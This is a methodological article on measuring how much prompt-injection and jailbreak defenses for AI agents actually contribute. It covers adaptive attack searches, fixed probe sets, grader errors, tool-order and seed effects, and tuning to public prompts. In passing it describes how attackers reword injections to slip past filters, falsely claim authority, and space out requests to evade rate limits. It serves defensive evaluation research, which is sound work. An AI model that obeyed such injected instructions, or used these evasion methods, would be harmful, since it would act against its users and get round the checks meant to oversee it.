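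Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be defeated, not how much computing that would take. MELON, a defense that runs an agent a second time with a dummy request and compares the two runs, let through 76% of attacks developed with no knowledge of it and 95% of those developed with knowledge of its design. The twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues tested did not include any that restrict what an agent may do, such as permission checks. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), bypassed all eight defenses it tested, with success rates above 50%.

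### Adaptive attacks with the defense on and off

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent with and without each defense, so their results show both effects. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, and the table shows the most successful of each kind for every configuration.

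| Defense | Best fixed attack | Effect | Best adaptive attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | | 57.5% | |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 41.7 points | 25.0% | 32.5 points |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 40.5 points | 50.0% | 7.5 points |
| MELON | 6.0% | 40.2 points | 30.0% | 27.5 points |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 20.7 points | 27.5% | 30.0 points |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 15.0 points | 57.5% | 0 points |

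Under the fixed attacks, PIGuard appears to contribute as much as MetaSecAlign and twice as much as Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but it contributes much less than either under adaptive attacks. Prompt Sandwiching contributes more under adaptive attacks than under fixed ones, so adaptation doesn't always shrink a defense's effect.

The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks took so many resources that they ran on only 40, chosen because the undefended agent was vulnerable in them. The success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks therefore aren't directly comparable, though each effect compares the same cases with the defense on and off. PIGuard's 7.5-point effect is the difference between 23 and 20 successes in 40 cases. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 points.

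### AutoDojo

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this kind of test for prompt injection. A language model generates new injections for each defended agent, with only each attempt's success rate as feedback, and stops after six rounds. They tested ten defenses on 389 attack cases from an existing benchmark and compared the results with those of the benchmark's fixed attack. The table shows results for five of the defenses applied to GPT-4o-mini. Its last column assumes an attacker who uses the fixed attack or the new ones, whichever succeeds more often.

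| Defense | Fixed attack | New attacks | Effect, fixed attack | Effect, better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | | |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.6 points | 58.6 points |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 58.6 points | 30.6 points |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 56.0 points | 52.2 points |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 51.4 points | 43.2 points |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 46.0 points | 25.2 points |

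PIGuard and CaMeL are equally effective against the fixed attack, but adapting the attack halves PIGuard's effect and leaves CaMeL's unchanged. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter look for text that resembles an instruction, and an attacker can reword that text. Rewording helps much less against CaMeL, which checks where the details of each tool call came from, and DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request. However, the agent completed only 26.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 43.9% with PIGuard and 66.7% with no defense.

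The fixed attack was almost useless for testing defenses around Claude Haiku 4.5, because it succeeded in only about 1 of the 389 cases even with no defense. The new attacks raised the success rate without a defense to only 1.8%, so they could not show much about the defenses either. Measuring what a guardrail adds to such a model requires stronger attacks, and without them a small measured effect is not evidence that the guardrail is useless.

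### Fifteen rounds against a fresh defender

An attacker can also adapt within a single campaign. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three commercial models attack one another in 21 invented office and consumer tasks, such as reviewing a paper or keeping an earlier user's password secret. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see its previous attempts and the replies. The defending model started afresh each round.

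In the first round alone, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of 945 contests, depending on the defending model. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%. (In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues report 8.3% to 19.0%.) The extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In a separate comparison where all attackers had 15 attempts, those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none.

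The researchers also ran an on/off test in which the attacker started over against each version. The defense was a paragraph telling the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, it cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 contests to 70, a drop of about 15 percentage points. The effect varied widely between tasks. In two tasks where attackers falsely claimed authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. In the password task, attackers succeeded 18 times whether or not the paragraph was included.

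The researchers saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them to see what a fixed test would have found. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally defeated, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Saved attacks can therefore make a new target look much safer than it is. They can also exaggerate what a defense contributes. Suppose a tester saves attacks that succeeded with a defense off, replays them with it on, and finds that 60% succeed. If the tester compared this with the original 100%, they would credit the defense with a 40-point drop, although about a third of the attacks might have failed on replay with the defense still off. The tester has to replay the saved attacks in both configurations to measure the defense's effect.

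### Giving both searches an equal chance

If the attacker searches harder against one configuration than the other, the measured effect will partly reflect that difference in effort. The following procedure keeps the comparison fair.

1. Choose the attack methods, starting material and budget before the test, and use the same ones in both configurations.
2. Search separately in each configuration, with several independent restarts.
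3. Replay the best attacks from each configuration against the other.
4. Run the leading attacks again on fresh trials and use only those results.
5. Take the highest rate in each configuration and subtract.

The number of calls an attack may make to the target model can change which attack succeeds more often. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jailbreak methods at equal numbers of calls. Against a small Llama model, a method that refines its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, and one that tries random variations succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random method succeeded on 96.0% and the refining method on 91.5%.

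A defense's effect can also change with the number of attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 20% when a defense is off and 5% when it is on. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The defense lowers this chance by 15 percentage points for one attempt, 45 for five, and less than 1 for a hundred. Testers should report the effect for several numbers of attempts, since results for only one would not show this change.

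*Fair ASR* counts calls to the target because every attacker has to make them and companies can limit them or suspend the attacker's account. But some methods reduce target calls by making many calls to a helper model, so a tester should record those too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) objects that giving every method the same budget can mean running some outside the conditions they were designed for. This is a good reason for care when ranking attacks, but it matters less for ablation, which runs each method under the same conditions with the defense on and off.

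*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) is about defenses that degrade a model's answers to stop competitors from training copies on them. When a defense also makes the service worse for honest users, the paper suggests a minimum number of tries to allow the attacker. If an honest user needs three tries to get a correct answer, an attacker should get at least three per question, since nothing limits the attacker to fewer.

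These searches need restarts because their results depend on chance, as the repeated runs by Alotaibi and Ahmed showed. The best attack from a search also needs fresh trials, because its measured success rate is partly luck. If a search tries 100 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%, the best one will usually appear to succeed 50% or 60% of the time.

The third step catches searches that missed a stronger attack that was already known. Ma and colleagues did not let their search return its starting attacks unchanged, which is how the old fixed attack could beat the new ones against undefended GPT-4o-mini. In another test by Jain and colleagues, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds cut attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%. Rewriting the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with memory was meant to raise success but lowered it further, to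 14.8%. A real attacker would have kept the old instructions, so the 26-point drop is a better estimate of the memory's effect than the 43-point drop.

Testers need several attack methods because the best one varies with the target. In an earlier section, adding a second attack changed the ranking of defenses. In the paper-review task, Google's Gemini was the only defending model that often failed. Each attacking model faced it in 20 contests. Another copy of Gemini won 15, Anthropic's Claude Opus won 11 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won none. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have seen no successful attacks against Gemini, and so could not have measured how many a defense prevents.

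Human testers find attacks that automated searches miss. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% and people succeeded in all of them. The comparison was unequal because the human result combines the successes of hundreds of people. Testers would also carry what they learn from one configuration to the next, so each should be randomly assigned to only one. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers which defenses are in place.

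### Why the best attack found is only a lower bound

The formula for the adaptive effect uses the best attack that exists, but a test can use only the best one it found. Each measured maximum is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on anything. If the search falls short of the true maximum by s₀ points with the defense off and by s₁ with it on, then

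measured effect = true effect + s₁ − s₀.

Equal budgets don't make s₀ and s₁ equal. A defense that hinders the search, for example by hiding gradients, increases s₁ and looks better than it is, while a search that does badly against the undefended system increases s₀ and makes the defense look worse than it is.

These shortfalls can be large, as in the 40 cases used by He, Wang and colleagues. The researchers had picked cases in which at least one simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended agent. An attacker free to choose an old attack for each case could have succeeded in all 40, but the best adaptive method succeeded in 23, so s₀ is at least 42.5 points. Attackers got past PIGuard in at least half the cases, so its true effect there could be anywhere from 0 to 50 points, and the measured effect of 7.5 points doesn't narrow that range much.

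In *AutoDojo*, the attack's success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0% after two rounds of search to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so the standard six rounds had not reached the maximum. Giving the search more information, including PIGuard's own scores, lowered the rate to 23.4%. The best possible attacker could have ignored the extra information, so the drop reflects a weakness of the search.

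A failed attack campaign is still some evidence that a defense is good, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the strength of that evidence. Suppose a campaign would defeat a bad defense 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. It would then fail nine times as often against the good defense (90% versus 10%), so a failure is strong evidence. If it would defeat the bad defense only 10% of the time and the good one 5%, it would fail about as often against both (90% and 95%), so a failure is almost no evidence. The calculation requires an estimate of how often the campaign defeats bad defenses, which a tester can get by running it on defenses known to be weak or by planting weaknesses, as Zimmermann and colleagues did.

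### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attacks are easy enough to run on every new version of a system, and other people can repeat the test with the same inputs. They also allow a paired comparison, because each attack runs against both configurations. Suppose 40 out of 100 attacks succeed in both configurations, 20 succeed only with the defense off, and 2 succeed only with it on. The defense lowers the success rate by 18 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. With a separate set of 100 attacks for each configuration and the same success rates, the margin would be about 14 points. A paired test also shows which attacks the defense stopped, which helps engineers fix the defense.

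A fixed test is therefore a good way to notice that an update has broken a defense. It can also rule out a defense with little effort, since a defense that fails against old attacks will not do better against an attacker who can reuse them. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defense works.

### When the worst case is the wrong measure

The adaptive formula assumes an attacker who always finds the best attack, but many real attackers don't. Some copy attacks from the internet and give up when these fail. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may have one chance and never learn whether it worked, which is closer to the first round in the tests by Jain and colleagues than to the fifteenth. But if the target is a product anyone can buy, that person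 can practice on a private copy. An agent's own mistakes involve no attacker, so the right test for them is a fixed sample of ordinary tasks.

An operator who faces both kinds of attacker can average the two effects, weighted by each kind's share of attempts. If 10% of attempts in the two-route example come from adaptive attackers and the rest use route A whether or not the defense is on, the weighted effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 points. The maximum also doesn't reflect how much work an attack takes. A defense that raises the work needed from an hour to a month may deter nearly all attackers without changing the worst case.

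Such averages make sense when the harm grows with the number of successful attacks, as with spam or petty fraud. They are a poor guide when a single success, such as getting detailed help with a biological weapon, could be disastrous, because the most capable attacker determines the risk. The weights can also change quickly. Once one adaptive attacker publishes route B, everyone who was copying route A can switch to it, and the defense's value falls from 55 points toward 10.

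## Checking what the test holds fixed

Even if the attacker starts afresh against each configuration, the evaluator still reuses the other test assets, from the target model to the grader. If a flaw in one of them raises both success rates by the same amount, its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. But many flaws affect one configuration more than the other, and these can create an on/off difference that the defense didn't cause or hide one that it did.

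| Reused part | How it can create a difference | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The defense recognizes these particular prompts | The model refuses these prompts without help |
| Harm categories | Most prompts come from categories the defense covers | The prompts leave those categories out |
| Target model version | The provider updates the model between the two runs | The model resists nearly every attack by itself |
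| Grader | It mistakes ordinary actions that the defense blocks for attacks | It misses most successful attacks |
| Blocking threshold | It is so strict that the defense blocks almost everything | It suits a different kind of text |
| Order of tools | The order changes along with the defense | The attacker's tool comes last, where the agent rarely picks it |
| Random seed | A lucky seed coincides with "on" | A lucky seed coincides with "off" |
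| Scoring of failed runs | Crashes that the defense causes count as stopped attacks | Crashes without the defense count as stopped attacks |

### When a grading error cancels

Suppose a grader recognizes a fraction *s* of the attacks that really succeed, and wrongly reports success for a fraction *f* of those that fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*.

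Suppose the grader counts a share *s* of successful attacks as successes, and also a share *f* of failed ones. If *s* and *f* are the same with the defense on and off, the measured effect is (*s* − *f*) times the true effect. For example, if *s* = 100% and *f* = 20%, a defense that lowers the real attack success rate from 50% to 10% appears to lower it from 60% to 28%, a drop of 32 percentage points instead of 40.

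The error is more serious if the defense changes *f*. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time with or without the defense, but the defense blocks the ordinary actions that the grader mistakes for attacks. The measured rate falls from 24% to 5%, so a defense with no effect on attack success appears to reduce it by 19 percentage points.

A real grader had about this rate of false alarms. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited software for testing prompt injection against AI agents. The software's grader recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw regraded 258 recorded attack runs by checking the details of each tool call, and the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Under the old grader, a defense that merely stopped the agent from querying a database could have looked effective.

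Other grading errors mostly cancel. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from the output of an agent's tools. On Agent Security Bench, a public set of attacks on agents, the filter cut attack success from 68.75% to 16.33%. The paper attributes the remaining successes to harmless attacker tools, because the benchmark counts any call to one as a successful attack. Those calls count whether the filter is on or off, so the 52-point difference may be about right, but the filter appears to miss one attack in six.

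Test prompts can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a jailbreak comparison for this. Its highest success rates, over 80%, came from a category of political requests, and many such prompts are not harmful. A guardrail that blocked the harmless ones would get credit for false refusals.

### Repeating a mistake exactly

Perfect agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a result measures what the evaluator thinks it does, because a flawed prompt set or grader causes the same error every time.

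In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found that repeated runs added no evidence in their own experiment, which tested whether tampering with the text that describes an agent's tools could redirect the agent. The 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 different requests, built from 15 tasks, three versions of the tool descriptions and four models. Every repeat agreed because the models always chose their most likely next word.

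Their grader could also report a successful attack only if the run was labeled as having tampered descriptions. The same authorized behavior therefore counted as harmless under one label and as an attack under the other. They write that reproducibility "made the error exactly reproducible". Regrading without the labels changed 58 verdicts of attack or attempted attack to authorized behavior, leaving three confirmed leaks of protected data and one unauthorized forwarding.

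The records also listed different defense conditions, but in 168 groups of runs that should have differed in this way, the software had never applied the defenses, so the models received identical prompts and returned identical outputs. An ablation based on these records would have found an effect of exactly zero, with no variation.

Attacks can fail to reach the agent in the same way. In the software that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attack texts never reached it. The program recognized only four names for places to plant a text and skipped all others without a warning, but still counted each run as an attack. The reported attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was 62.8% in this software and 0% in Shaw's corrected version, where the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because nobody adapted those attacks to it.

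An evaluator can catch such faults by recording whether each attack reached the agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, labels a trial inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning about one.

### A number that nobody chose

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) measured how much test results depend on details of a run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defense. They call these details content-free state. Most of their experiments used 400 cases from Agent Security Bench. Each case gives an agent, such as a simulated financial analyst, two ordinary tools and one that belongs to the attacker.

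The benchmark's code stores the names of these tools in a Python set, a collection with no fixed order. Each time Python starts, it generates a random number called the hash seed, which affects the order of the set's items. The seed can therefore determine whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

All seven open models tested as agents gave identical outcomes in every case when run twice with the same seed on the same server. When only the seed changed, an average of 14.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed, and at most 17.0%. Its overall attack success rate never moved by more than 5 points, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. Comparing only the overall rates can therefore hide changes in individual cases. Gemma-3-27B had the same 8.2% attack success rate under two seeds, although the verdicts differed in 7.0% of cases.

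The order of the tools explained all the differences in verdict between seeds. In 5,439 comparisons, the two seeds happened to produce the same order, and the verdict never differed. All 1,313 differences occurred in the other 15,331 comparisons, where the order differed.

Sorting the tools by name introduced a bias. The names of the attacker's tools all start with a capital letter and those of the ordinary tools with a lowercase one. Computers normally sort capitals first, so sorting put the attacker's tool at the top of every list, and reverse sorting put it at the bottom. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 118 of 400 cases with the reversed list and in 193 with the sorted one, a rise of almost 19 percentage points. The success rate rose by about 6.5 points for two other models and changed by at most 2.5 for the remaining four. The gap between the rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B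 was 0.4 points with the reversed list and 12.6 with the sorted one.

Tool order matters when attackers can choose where their tool appears. An operator then needs the attack success rate for the worst position, which is 48.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Language models used as defenses have the same weakness. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models to judge 98 proposed tool calls, and presented the same evidence in several orders. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the calls depending on the order. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%, each time between allowing the call and blocking it.

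### How large an effect has to be

Bounite and Iklassov propose a test for whether such details could explain a defense's measured effect. Each changed verdict moves the success rate by one case, so if a new seed changes a share *I*₀ of the undefended verdicts and a share *I*₁ of the defended ones, the measured effect can move by at most *I*₀ + *I*₁. It moves that far only if every change pushes the effect in the same direction.

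1. Run the system with the defense off and on, at two different seeds.
2. Count the verdicts that change between seeds in each configuration, and add the two shares. The sum is the margin.
3. Attribute the effect to the defense only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds.

The benchmark's sandwich defense repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered attack success by 4.5 points at one seed and 1.8 at the other. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 undefended verdicts and 44 of the defended ones, so the margin is (59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 points. Both drops are smaller than the margin, so under this test they can't be attributed to the defense. Another defense, instructional prevention, adds a warning around the task. On Mistral-Nemo-12B it lowered attack success by 26.2 and 25.1 points, well above the margin of 6.2, so it passes.

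This margin is a worst case and much wider than an ordinary margin of error. The sandwich defense lowered attack success on Qwen3-32B by 18.5 and 16.0 points, and that model's undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds, but the defense still failed the test because the margin was 21.0 points. Most evaluators who had drawn the seeds at random would reasonably credit the defense with that drop. The worst-case margin is useful when someone with an interest in the result could have picked the settings, or when a setting pushes most cases in the same direction, as sorting did in 84 of the 93 verdicts it changed for Llama-3.1-8B.

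Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a defense does nothing. Bounite and Iklassov later ran the sandwich defense on Llama-3.1-8B under eight new random tool orders, with the analysis fixed in advance. Attack success fell under all eight orders, by 4.8 points on average.

Many published effects are about as small as the 5-point change that the hash seed alone caused in Llama-3.1-8B's success rate. The Agent Security Bench paper reports 39 effects for these three kinds of defense, and 32 of them are no larger than 5 points. It gives each effect as a single figure, with no number of runs or measure of variation.

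### Eighteen combinations of defense and agent

The researchers applied the test to three defenses on six of the agents. Five of the eighteen effects passed.

| Defense | Agent | Change in attack success at the two seeds | Margin | Stopped attacks in which the agent used no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | 69% |
| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
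| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
| Delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | 14% |

(Changes and margins are in percentage points. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is the least secure, because it fails if the margin uses the pair of seeds that disagreed most.)

Delimiters, which mark where the user's task begins and ends, protected one agent and made another more vulnerable. The sandwich defense never passed.

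The last column shows a problem that the test can't detect. The benchmark records a failed attack whenever the attacker doesn't reach the goal, even if the agent does nothing. Under instructional prevention, the share of cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B used any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. The defense stopped 110 attacks at the first seed, but in 76 of them the agent was harmless because it wrote out a plan instead of acting.

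Some of the protection may still be real. When Mistral-Nemo-12B used a tool, attack success fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. The defense also affects which cases involve tool use, however, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Delimiters reduced Qwen3.5-9B's tool use from 80.8% to 44.2%, but when it used a tool, attacks succeeded about as often as before (24.5% without the defense and 26.0% with it). The whole benefit therefore came from less tool use. Qwen3-8B used tools more often with delimiters, which partly explains why they made it more vulnerable.

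Instructional prevention also reduced ordinary task completion. Llama-3.1-8B completed 50.5% of its users' tasks without it and 17.0% with it. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), another test for agents, separates safety from inaction by also reporting the attack success rate among runs in which the agent finished the user's task. There can be very few such runs, and one of its 100% rates comes from three.

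### Failed runs counted as safe

Unlike a run with an inactive agent, a run that crashes measures nothing. Agent Security Bench can only record an attack as successful or failed, and it records a crash as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model's software rejected all 400 requests because of how the benchmark had formatted them, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

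A partial failure is harder to notice. With delimiters on, Mistral-Nemo-12B's software rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 when they were off. The benchmark's attack success rates were 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defense appeared to neither help nor hurt. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them, an increase the rejections had hidden. The increase is smaller than the 9.7-point margin, so the seed could explain it.

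Shaw found that the audited software reported a high rate of false refusals with every defense off, when nothing was there to refuse a request. The simulated files and mailboxes lacked items that the users' tasks required, and the software counted the resulting errors as false refusals by the defense. Shaw also tested a coding model that failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks, and listed its security as unmeasurable. A short test of ordinary ability with every defense off can expose both problems before any attack runs.

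### Seventeen probes and a rate limit

The four versions of the application in Maiorano's *Which Defense Closes Which Threat* were stubs, small programs that imitate a vulnerable AI service with simple scripted replies. Maiorano sent 17 fixed attack probes to each version and repeated this ten times, for 40 runs in total. In each run, the testing program counted the pieces of evidence it found of each problem. Each version's counts were the same in all ten runs, and the table shows these counts per run.

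| Problem | No defenses | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of hidden instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits appear to prevent jailbreaks and data leaks, although they don't examine the content of requests. One limit allowed five requests per second from each address, and the testing program sent all its probes quickly from a single address. The stub soon rejected everything, so the sequence of probes ended before any data leaked. An attacker who paused between requests would have obtained the data. Maiorano explains the cause and warns that the leak would return if an operator later relaxed the rate limit.

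A second experiment showed how large the error was. When 360 requests were sent in rapid succession, the version with only usage limits seemed to block at least 98% of them. After Maiorano added a 0.3-second pause between requests, the same version blocked none.

That experiment used 60 attack prompts and five rewordings of each, written by a language model. The refusal filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreak prompts and 5% of the reworded ones. For attempts to extract hidden instructions, it blocked 25% of the originals, which was only two prompts out of eight, and none of the reworded ones.

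A bigger problem than rewording was that the filter blocked only a fifth of the jailbreak prompts in the larger set even in their original wording, though it had eliminated every jailbreak finding in the 17-probe test. The two tests count success differently, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the filter's eight text patterns cover most of the tricks in the small set.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter and got the same block rates. He concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable in this setup. That conclusion is doubtful because the grader counted a request as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal or an error code. If Gemini refused in its own words, the grader would probably have counted the attack as unblocked. An earlier version of the grader had the opposite fault. The stub added an apology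 to every ordinary reply, and the grader counted it as a refusal.

### Defenses tuned to public prompts

A defense can fit a public prompt set without anyone cheating. A developer may train on those prompts openly, collect them by accident with other text from the web, or keep whichever version scores best on them. Suppose 20 versions of a filter all truly block 70% of attacks, and their errors on a set of 100 prompts are independent. The best of them will typically appear to block about 78%. An on/off test with the same prompts will repeat that overestimate, so correcting it requires new prompts.

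*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that detectors learn the style of a collection. Fomin trained detectors on the internal activity of four language models, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The score was the chance that a random attack would rank above a random harmless prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 99.6% on unseen prompts from familiar collections, and 91.2% when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the models. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector can score well by recognizing the source rather than the attack.

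Finished products show larger gaps, though their causes are less certain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, which put it ahead of Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts. Young acknowledges that this doesn't prove any developer trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also subtler and of a different kind, and almost all of them were harmful, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless. Even within one public set, JailbreakBench, the guardrails' combined error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% depending on the category of harm.

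A prompt set may also contain fewer distinct requests than prompts, and blocking several versions of one request is weak evidence that a defense will block different requests. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, were near-duplicates. It also found that models' apparent safety depended heavily on the prompts' openly alarming wording.

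A threshold may also suit only the collection used to set it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three public detectors to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then used the same thresholds on other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. An ablation at a fixed threshold could therefore make the same detector look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the attacks tested.

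### Remedies and their costs

Some checks need almost no computing. Ahmed and Abbas recommend grading the same recorded behavior again after changing only the label that identifies its test condition. If the verdict changes, the grader is using the label. Comparing the model's input with the defense on and off shows whether the software applied the defense, but this check doesn't work for defenses that act only on the model's output.

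Evaluators should record failed runs as a separate outcome and report how many there were in each configuration. Leaving them out can mislead if the defense caused the failures. In one test of Mistral-Nemo-12B with delimiters, 120 attacks succeeded in the 329 cases that produced a result, and 71 cases failed to run. The success rate over all 400 cases could be from 30.0%, if none of the 71 would have succeeded, to 47.8%, if all of them would have.

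For the order of tools, Bounite and Iklassov replaced the hash seed with a separate shuffle for each case, computed from a secret number that the evaluator draws at random and records. With the same secret number, changing the hash seed no longer altered any verdict for any of the seven agents. Different shuffles still give different results, so the evaluator averages over several and uses the same ones with the defense on and off. If two shuffles disagree on a share *I* of *C* cases, and the cases vary independently, the average over *K* shuffles has a standard deviation of

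√(*I* / 2*CK*).

For Llama-3.1-8B, with *I* = 13.6% and *C* = 400, this is 1.3 points for one shuffle and 0.5 for eight. Using eight shuffles requires 16 runs instead of 2, and the 16 runs took 8 to 38 hours on a graphics processor, depending on the model. In simulated comparisons with six shuffles per configuration, the researchers detected an artificial 3-point effect every time, while a standard test on one run per configuration detected it 29.5% of the time.

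Held-out prompts, which the developers of a defense never see, are the main protection against tuning. People have to write and label them, and they protect less over time because each published result gives developers some information about them. If the evaluator replaces them, new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the old and new sets are run side by side at least once. Leaving whole collections out of training, as Fomin did, requires no new prompts, but the detector has to be retrained for each collection, which a customer can't do with a finished product.

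Adding target models multiplies the number of runs, but additional graders can score the saved responses. The main expense of adding graders is the human labels needed to check them, because agreement among graders, or between one grader's repeated verdicts, doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, describes a large evaluation in which each model grader's repeated verdicts were consistent but didn't track the quality it was supposed to judge. The review recommends comparing graders' verdicts with human labels on a sample, correcting for agreement by chance, and randomizing the order in which graders see the material.

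Finally, every configuration should receive harmless requests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations don't report how often a defense blocks legitimate behavior. Harmless requests also make comparisons fairer, because the evaluator can adjust each defense's threshold to give the same rate of false refusals before measuring attack success. Shaw argues that comparing model-based judges at their default settings mainly shows where their developers put the threshold. To measure a false refusal rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, an evaluator needs about 1,500 harmless requests per configuration, often far more than the number of attacks in the test.

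## Reporting results and reading those of AI developers

Fresh searches, unseen prompts and harmless requests all add runs, and few evaluators have the resources for every one. A worked plan shows how quickly the number of runs grows and what an evaluator loses by leaving some out.

### A plan with 2,400 searches

Suppose a company protects its office assistant with an input filter, an output classifier and a permission check, and an evaluator wants to know what each contributes against an adaptive attacker. Switching each of the three defenses on or off gives eight configurations. The evaluator chooses 100 harmful behaviors, such as mailing the customer list to a stranger, and runs the attack search three times per behavior in each configuration, starting from scratch each time. This takes 8 × 100 × 3 = 2,400 searches. With up to 50 calls to the assistant per search, the total is at most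 120,000 calls. Sending 1,500 harmless requests to every configuration adds only 12,000 more, because harmless requests need no search.

The three runs per behavior provide less information than three independent runs would, because some behaviors are easier to elicit than others and runs on the same behavior tend to agree. If the outcomes of two such runs have a correlation of ρ, the 300 searches in one configuration are as informative as 300 / (1 + 2ρ) independent ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a correlation of 0.62 on an undefended model, which would make the 300 searches equivalent to about 134 independent ones. Testing 300 different behaviors once each would take the same number of searches and give a much narrower margin of error. The evaluator should still repeat some of the searches, since that is the only way to find out how much the results depend on luck.

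If 2,400 searches are too many, there are several ways to save.

| What the evaluator runs instead | Searches | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One run per behavior | 800 | Any measure of luck in the search |
| 50 behaviors | 1,200 | Precision, since margins grow by about 40% |
| No defenses, the full stack, and the three stacks with one defense missing | 1,500 | Each defense's effect alone, and which pairs back each other up |
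| The full stack and the three stacks with one defense missing | 1,200 | Also the means to distinguish redundant defenses from useless ones |
| A balanced half of the configurations | 1,200 | The separation of each defense's effect from the interaction of the other two |
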